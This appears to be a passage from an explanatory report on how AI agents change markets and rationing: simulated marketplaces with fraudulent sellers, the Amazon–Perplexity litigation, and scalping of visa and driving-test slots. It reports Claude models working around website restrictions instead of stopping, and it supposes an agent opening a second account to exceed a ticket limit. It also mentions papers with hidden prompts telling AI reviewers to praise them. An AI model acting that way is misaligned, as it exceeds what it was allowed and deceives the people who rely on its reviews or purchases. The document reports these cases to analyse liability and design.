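The second market had 12 used-car sellers and 12 buyers. One AI model ran three, six or nine of the sellers, advertised poor cars as good ones and wrote each listing in a different style. When a seller's rating fell below 0.3 out of 1, the model replaced it with a new seller rated 0.8. That high starting rating made fraud easier than it would be in a market that distrusts newcomers.

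Fraudulent sellers took less than 5 percent of revenue when there were three of them, and 10 to 17 percent when there were nine. The buyers resisted fairly well, given that those nine made up three-quarters of all sellers. But bids fell from about ten per round to six. Some of that decline was probably unavoidable, since only three honest sellers were left.

The researchers also trained a small model in both markets. In the first, its steady prices helped its competitors, whose survival rate rose from zero to 68 percent. In the second, its detection rate for fraudulent sellers rose only from 88 to 92 percent. The trained model scored highest of 20 models on the researchers' combined measure, but it was the only one trained in these markets. It also trained against opponents that never adapted, whereas real fraudsters would.

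In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation by Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), customers' agents searched for businesses, asked for offers and paid. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but did much worse as the market grew. All of them strongly favored the first offer they received, which made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable as making a better offer. If newer models have the same bias, sellers will spend money on speed, as stock traders did. A buyer's agent could avoid this by waiting a few seconds and comparing all the offers.

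### Hunters and prey

An agent that trades on blockchains can seek MEV and can also lose money to others seeking it. Ye and colleagues studied the first case with real prices and the second with a simulation.

Researchers compared the price of ETH on three blockchains, using 23,000 trades. Between Arbitrum and Base, the average price gap was 0.013 percent, so a $10,000 trade could earn about $1.30 before costs of at least 70 cents. A $1,000 trade would earn about 13 cents, which wouldn't cover those costs. Between Ethereum and Arbitrum, the average gap was larger, at 0.044 percent, but costs were also higher, and trades generally had to be $50,000 or more to make a profit. These estimates assume that no rival makes the trade first, and the Ethereum figures come from a single 28-minute period. They suggest that a cheap agent won't be enough for an ordinary saver to compete with a trading firm,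 because the saver would also need a lot of money to trade with.

In the simulation, an attacker watched an agent's last 20 trades and tried to guess when and where the next would happen. If the agent followed a fixed routine, the attacker was always right. Moderate random changes to the agent's timing, trade size and route reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54 percent and cost the agent only a little profit.

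In the field, the bot on Base that guessed three wallets' regular trades made very little money, so predictable trading isn't always worth exploiting.

### The hopeful case

Bots mostly served brokers and point farmers, but anyone may soon have a capable agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) explore that possibility in *The Coasean Singularity?* The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist partly because searching, bargaining and making contracts in a market take time and money. If agents greatly reduce both, people can find better deals and bargain over things that weren't previously worth their time.

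Agents could also make better market designs practical. Some matching systems work best when everyone ranks every option, but few people would rank 300 apartments. An agent that knew its owner's tastes could do it in seconds. It could also tell a ticket seller how much a fan valued each seat on each night, and the seller could use this to plan a tour better than it could from the results of a race for tickets.

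Some rents might disappear if everyone could collect them. Suppose a bank budgets $2,000 for bonuses to 100 new customers, and only the ten who study the rules claim their $200. If agents claim for all 100, the bank can stay within its budget by cutting the bonus to $20. Ninety customers gain $20 each, and ten lose $180 each. Nobody then has much reason to farm the offer, and the other customers no longer subsidize the ten who study the rules.

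If every fan's agent is as fast as a broker's, a first-come sale becomes something like a lottery. A broker with many accounts still has an advantage, because each account is another entry.

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes giving each person's agent the same amount of a virtual currency to bid for shared resources. People who cared more about a resource could bid more for it, and being rich wouldn't help. But equal budgets reward anyone who can pose as several people, so this scheme also needs an identity check. Tomašev and colleagues recognize this need. They would prefer society to design agent markets deliberately and keep them partly separate from the human economy, so that a crash in one doesn't immediately spread to the other.

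Both papers also acknowledge that agents could cause harm. Shahidi and colleagues worry about congestion, because an agent that can request quotes without any effort may ask every seller. If 1,000 buyers each ask three plumbers for a quote, the plumbers write 3,000 quotes. If each buyer's agent asks 50 plumbers, they write 50,000 quotes for the same 1,000 jobs. Failed attempts by arbitrage bots have already used up capacity on Base in much the same way.

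A small charge per quote might prevent this. Postage for email failed partly because nobody had a practical way to collect it, but x402 already handles payments of a few cents. At 5 cents a quote, asking three plumbers would cost 15 cents and asking 50 would cost $2.50, so someone who needs 50 quotes could still get them.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that people with better agents may get better deals. In *Agent Bazaar*, some models let fraudulent sellers take a larger share of revenue than others did, and a customer may have no easy way to tell which model is more careful. Cheap or free agents could narrow this gap, but only if shops allow them.

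### Can a shop refuse to deal with an agent?

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been in court since November 2025 over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop for its user. In a letter sent before the suit, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of hiding the assistant's activity and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Perplexity replied that a user's agent "works for you, not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

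In March 2026 a judge barred the assistant from Amazon accounts under federal and California computer-crime laws. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes:

1. The user asks the assistant to find or buy something.
2. The assistant sends pictures of the browser window to Perplexity's servers.
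3. The servers send back instructions, such as where to click.
4. The browser on the user's own computer contacts Amazon.

The federal law punishes "whoever" deliberately accesses a computer without permission. The court held that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant is only a tool, so the user was the one accessing Amazon. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

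The ruling is narrow. The law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis, *Tool or Intruder* (2026), notes that the result might differ for an agent running on its developer's own servers. The court said that Amazon could still restrict access through its terms of service. Such terms can be effective. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ successfully resisted LinkedIn's computer-crime claim on appeal but later accepted a $500,000 judgment after a court found it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

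On September 10 the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had also just blocked Muse, a Meta assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it.

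Amazon has some good reasons to want control. It says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says the agent can't see passwords. A shop that can't recognize agents will also struggle to stop one operator from running hundreds of them.

But Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages, and a customer may want an agent in order to avoid those pages. Amazon earns money from advertising in its store, so it could lose advertising revenue to honest agents that find the cheapest suitable product. If large shops can exclude every agent they dislike, customers may be left with the shops' own agents, which have less reason to recommend a competitor. A rule that required agents to identify themselves, and let shops exclude them only for specific abuse, would address Amazon's security concerns without letting it exclude any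 agent it dislikes. The signed identities that some agents already use would make such a rule easier to apply.

### Who is liable when nobody ordered the evasion?

The ruling against Amazon treats an agent's actions as its user's, which is fair when the agent does what the user asked, but agents sometimes do something else. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic was both the developer and the user, so it was clearly responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds an agent and someone else uses it.

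Suppose a fan asks an agent for six tickets to a concert with a limit of four, and the agent opens a second account under another name. The BOTS Act applies to any person who circumvents a ticket limit. If the agent is only a tool, that person may be the fan, who never suggested a second account and may not know it exists. The FTC can seek civil penalties only from someone who knew the conduct was prohibited or reasonably should have known, so the fan would probably escape a fine. Fraud would be even harder to prove, because it requires an intent to deceive. At the appeal hearing in the Amazon case, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" (Stockopedia carries the exchange.)

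The developer didn't choose the concert or the second account either, but it can do more than a fan to prevent such evasion. It can train the agent to stop at a purchase limit, and it can look for evasion across many customers. A developer that knows its models work around restrictions will also find it harder to call the next case unforeseeable. The Ninth Circuit left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions under other laws, including negligence law.

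In a comment published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls an older precedent involving ticket bots, Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG. RMG supplied software to brokers and, as Goldman understands it, helped disguise where their requests came from. Goldman asks whether the new reasoning would have left Ticketmaster to pursue only the brokers, or whether Amazon could still beat Perplexity under the other legal theories that worked against RMG. Either way, courts may have to decide how much a supplier can help its users before it counts as a participant.

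Brokers could benefit from this uncertainty. The FTC drew much of its case against Elite Events from the firm's own emails and training documents. A broker with a capable agent could tell it only to buy as many tickets as possible and let it discover that this takes dozens of accounts. The agent's logs might show every step, but a broker who expects a lawsuit has little reason to keep them. Ignorance would be a much weaker defense if the law required commercial buyers to keep these logs and held them responsible for evasion they could have found in them.

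## What happens to public services that ration by effort or waiting?

Public services often charge little or nothing, so more people may want them than the staff can serve. Forms, queues and delays reduce demand by taking up people's time, but AI agents can now do much of the form-filling and waiting for them.

### Effort as a price

Economists call such burdens "ordeals." A person has to bear them to get a benefit, and they do nobody else any good. Waiting time is the most common ordeal, according to *Strategic sorting* (Zeckhauser, 2020).

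The idea that effort can screen applicants comes from Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*. In their example, one person would get 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10. If the effort of qualifying takes away 11 units, the first person still applies and comes out 89 ahead, while the second stays away, so the office doesn't have to work out who needs the benefit more.

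If an agent does the paperwork and the effort of applying falls to 1 unit, both people apply. If the office can afford to help both, the person in greater need saves 10 units of effort and only the taxpayer is worse off. If the office can help only one, it needs another way to choose between them.

Agents weaken ordeals such as filling in a form or repeatedly refreshing a booking page, but not those that people must go through in person. Nichols and Zeckhauser also discuss two ordeals of the second kind, making patients stay in a hospital before an insurer pays and making welfare recipients do menial work. A long delay is somewhere in between, because an agent can hold a place in the queue but its owner still goes without the service for months.

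### When people had to apply

An ordeal helps only if it deters mainly people who don't need the benefit. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Targeting*, tested this in 400 Indonesian villages with a program that paid very poor families about $130 a year for six years. In half the villages, families had to travel to a registration site, wait in line and answer questions about their house and possessions. In the rest, officials visited families they thought might qualify and automatically enrolled those who passed the same test.

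The families who got money in the application villages were poorer, consuming 21 percent less per person than recipients in the other villages. The very poorest households were also twice as likely to receive the benefit in the application villages. Moving the registration site farther away reduced the number of applicants, both rich and poor, without improving the selection further.

The researchers argue that better-off families didn't apply because they expected to fail the test, so even a small effort wasn't worthwhile. A family with a one in 500 chance of slipping through would expect to gain about $1.60 from applying. That is too little to justify half a day's work, but enough to justify telling an agent to send in a form. If applying took no effort, the test would have to screen out all the better-off families who now don't apply.

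Even in the application villages, only about 60 percent of the very poor applied.

### When help disappeared

Staff at local US Social Security Administration offices help people apply for disability benefits. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the effects of closing some of these offices. Applications from the surrounding areas fell by 10 percent, but the number of people who ended up with benefits fell by 16 percent, because the closings mainly discouraged people who would have qualified. The effect was largest for people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

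Longer waits and slower processing at neighboring offices accounted for more than half of the fall in applications, while the extra driving accounted for only 4 percent.

The American and Indonesian results differ, perhaps because the kinds of burden differ. High earners give up more potential income than low earners when they wait in line, but a complicated form can be hardest for the people who most need the benefit. Deshpande and Li show that when it is, Nichols and Zeckhauser's model predicts worse targeting.

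Deshpande and Li estimate that 118 closings had a net social cost of $1.2 billion under the government's current standard of disability. If only the most severely disabled people deserve benefits, the closings did more good than harm.

### Visa appointments on the black market

VFS Global, a company that runs visa application centers for governments, gives out appointments free on a first-come, first-served basis. The same conditions let scalpers capture the German consulates' interview slots. In August 2026 the company said that up to 20 percent of bookings in some markets may be fraudulent, according to *Правила тикета* (Gurianov, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. The figure describes the worst markets, and Izvestia, not the company, said it was probably linked to bots.

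The trade is easier to follow in Türkiye, where applicants compete for Schengen visa appointments. In June 2026 the trade minister confirmed a government review of seven companies accused of capturing slots with bots, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry investigates bot-driven resale of Schengen visa appointments*. That month, five European countries warned applicants about unauthorized intermediaries and announced new protections for their booking systems, according to Cumhuriyet's *Schengen randevularında 'karaborsa' iddiası incelemede* (2026). VFS Global says it has restricted suspicious internet addresses and strengthened its one-time passwords.

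These measures evidently didn't end the trade. soL Haber's *VFS Global, Schengen, vize başvurusu ve randevu rezilliği* complained that nothing had changed after the crackdown. In December, Polish visa appointments in Türkiye began requiring facial recognition. Brokers were charging up to 1,000 euros for an urgent booking, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Facial recognition introduced to curb Schengen visa appointment black market*.

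A face check at booking should stop brokers from stockpiling slots under invented names. But a broker's real clients can still scan their own faces, so brokers will keep their speed advantage unless the booking system switches to a daily lottery like the one Hakimov and colleagues proposed.

### Driving tests in Britain

A British driving test costs £62 on a weekday and £75 at other times, according to *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* by the DVSA, the government agency that runs the tests. The National Audit Office found that learners were paying up to £500 for a slot on the black market, according to The Independent's *What learner drivers need to know about changes to driving test booking* (2026).

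The DVSA changed the rules in three steps, with the dates set out in DVSA's *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service*:

- Since March 31, 2026, learners have been able to change a booking only twice. The old limit was six, according to DVSA's *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*.
- Since May 12, only the learner has been able to book or change a test. Instructors used to be able to do it for them.
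- Since June 9, learners have been able to move a test only to a nearby center.

The agency also checks identity and asks for consent when two learners swap tests. All this makes it harder to hold a slot under one name and sell it to someone else. The results by the end of July appear in DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026):

| | End of March 2026 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Test centers showing a 24-week wait** | 182 | 143 |
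| **Weeks until at least 10% of appointments are available** | 22.1 | 20.7 |
| **Share of appointments still available to book** | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| **Median time between booking and taking a test** | 9.0 weeks | 11.1 weeks |

The first three measures improved, but the rules were not the only cause. The number of examiners had risen by 10.9 percent in a year, and in July they carried out a record 197,295 tests, about 15 percent more than in July 2025. Resale prices would show the effect on scalping more directly, but the agency's update doesn't include them.

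The median wait for a driving test got longer. The DVSA expected this because it had closed the unofficial routes to an earlier test. Learners who had used those routes to pick up other people's cancellations now have to wait for the date they booked. This is a loss for learners who were paying for such a service, but a gain in fairness for those who were waiting behind them.

Honest users have faced other problems. Instructors complain that they can no longer see which tests are available, so they can't plan lessons around them. Learners who struggle to manage a booking have lost their instructor's help, and the agency is only now designing a way for them to appoint someone to act for them.

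### Cover letters that stop meaning anything

Scalpers cause trouble in visa and driving test bookings, but a system that rations by effort can fail without them if every applicant uses an agent just once, for an honest purpose.

A worker well suited to a job, for example, finds it easier to write a convincing application letter, so the letter is some evidence of fit even if the job involves no writing. Galdin and Silbert measured this in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), using data from Freelancer.com, where people bid for small coding jobs, mostly for between $30 and $250. Before language models became common, making an application one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26.

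Afterwards, employers paid much less attention to tailoring, and they were right to, because it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

To see how this could affect hiring, the researchers simulated the earlier market without written applications. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19 percent less often, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Ratings and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability, so employers couldn't rely on them instead. Wages fell by 5 percent, partly because employers had little left to compare except price.

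Total gains to workers and employers fell by only 1 percent, though, because workers no longer spent time writing letters and employers paid less for the weaker workers they hired. The main effect was on who got the work. The simulation assumes that employers find no substitute for the letters, such as a short paid trial, so it may overstate how long the damage would last.

### Curl and the flood of security reports

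Curl is a free data-transfer tool that much other software relies on. Its developers used to pay people who reported security flaws. In 2025 they received more than twice as many reports as in earlier years, many of them AI-written accounts of flaws that didn't exist.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, first tried to keep paying for reports and filter out the junk, according to LWN, a news site about free software. The project asked people to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It also banned users, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

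The junk reports did disappear, but the total number of reports still rose. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 percent described a confirmed vulnerability, about the same share as before AI. By late May, more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026).

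The end of payments probably doesn't explain why the reports improved. When a reader asked what curl had done, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed." Developers of more than 20 other projects told him they had seen the same trend. People also report flaws for reasons other than money, such as public credit.

At one report a day, with 15 percent confirmed, curl would receive about 55 reports of real vulnerabilities a year and about 310 that are duplicates, mistakes or about harmless bugs. A small team has to read them all, because any of them could describe a serious flaw. In September a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's new scanner, reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer in rare conditions. Stenberg called it one of the worst in a long time.

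Since October 26, curl has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Such flaws made up more than 90 percent of reports in recent years. The change gives attackers a little longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. Stenberg accepts this because the maintainers are close to the limit of what they can handle.

Stenberg also urges people to include a script that triggers the flaw and, if possible, a fix. This takes effort, but unlike the effort in an ordinary ordeal, it saves the maintainers work. The script is useful even if an AI wrote it, because the maintainers can run it and see whether it triggers the flaw.

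### Grant applications and public comments

Funding agencies can't automatically check whether a research proposal is good. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, found that one scientist had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. Since September 2025, it has accepted no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher.

Few researchers had been sending more than six applications, so the limit inconveniences few of them but also can't do much about a general increase. If every scientist used an agent to send four applications instead of two, reviewers would have twice as much to read and nobody would have reached the limit.

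Fake comments flooded a public consultation before language models could write well. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student used software to submit more than 7.7 million under invented names.

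Many fake comments repeated the same text, so officials could group them, but an AI agent can word each one differently. Officials can still read a sample to learn what arguments people have, but they can't learn how many people hold a view by counting comments.

### When more claims are good news

Claims for a benefit may rise simply because more of the people entitled to it are applying. The disability applicants who gave up when their local office closed needed help with a form, and an agent could give that help at any hour and in their own language.

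There is little direct evidence yet on how AI agents affect benefit claims, but an earlier trial of human help suggests what to expect. Researchers offered assistance to Americans who were probably eligible for food stamps but hadn't enrolled. According to Deshpande and Li's summary of the results, the average recipient was healthier and received a smaller benefit when help was offered. The people it brought in were therefore less needy than those who had enrolled by themselves, though they were still entitled to the money.

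The same paper offers a simple test that an office could use, which is that targeting improves if approvals rise by a larger percentage than applications. Suppose an office used to receive 1,000 claims and approve 500. If agents raise claims to 1,500 and approvals to 800, the new claimants are on average more deserving than the old ones. If approvals rise only to 600, the average claim is weaker. In that case, 100 more people get help they qualify for, but staff have 400 more rejections to process.

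The test works only if the standard for approval stays the same. An agent that uses phrases that impress examiners could raise approvals even if the same people apply, so the office should also check a random sample of approved claims against medical records or other evidence the agent didn't write.

### Who loses under each remedy?

An institution that can no longer ration by effort has to use another method, and each method disadvantages a different group.

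| Response | Who loses most | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit per person** | People with several genuine claims | Accounts are free, or everyone sends one more |
| **Refundable deposit** | People without spare cash | The institution can't tell who deserves a refund |
| **Lottery** | People with the greatest need or the best case | Entering is free and almost everyone does |
| **AI review** | People with unusual cases or poor agents | Applicants learn what the reviewer rewards |

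A limit per person does the least harm where the institution already knows who people are, as in the H-1B visa lottery after it began counting entrants by passport. A benefits office also knows who its applicants are, but the curl software project accepts reports from people who give only a nickname.

A deposit would suit bug reports to curl better than applications for benefits. Someone who reports a flaw for professional credit could risk $20 on being right, though a student might hesitate. A person applying for food stamps may not have $20, and asking for it would keep out the people the program exists to help.

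Lotteries are cheap to run and hard to game if each person gets one entry, but they ignore need. Suppose 1,000 people want 100 places, so each has a 10 percent chance. If agents enter another 4,000 people who want a place only mildly, everyone's chance falls to 2 percent, including the chance of anyone who needs a place urgently. One compromise is to hold the draw only among applications that pass a basic check. The British Academy has awarded some small research grants this way since 2022. Reviewers still have to read every application, but they no longer have to rank the ones that pass.

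AI review is the only one of the four that reduces the work of reading applications, so it can keep up with a surge in them that the others only divide up. But applicants will adapt to it. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. Even without such tricks, an applicant whose agent writes in a style the AI reviewer scores highly may beat one with a stronger case. People with rare illnesses or complicated lives are at particular risk, because the past decisions used to train the system include few cases like theirs. They would need a right to appeal to a human, but agents can write appeals as easily as claims.
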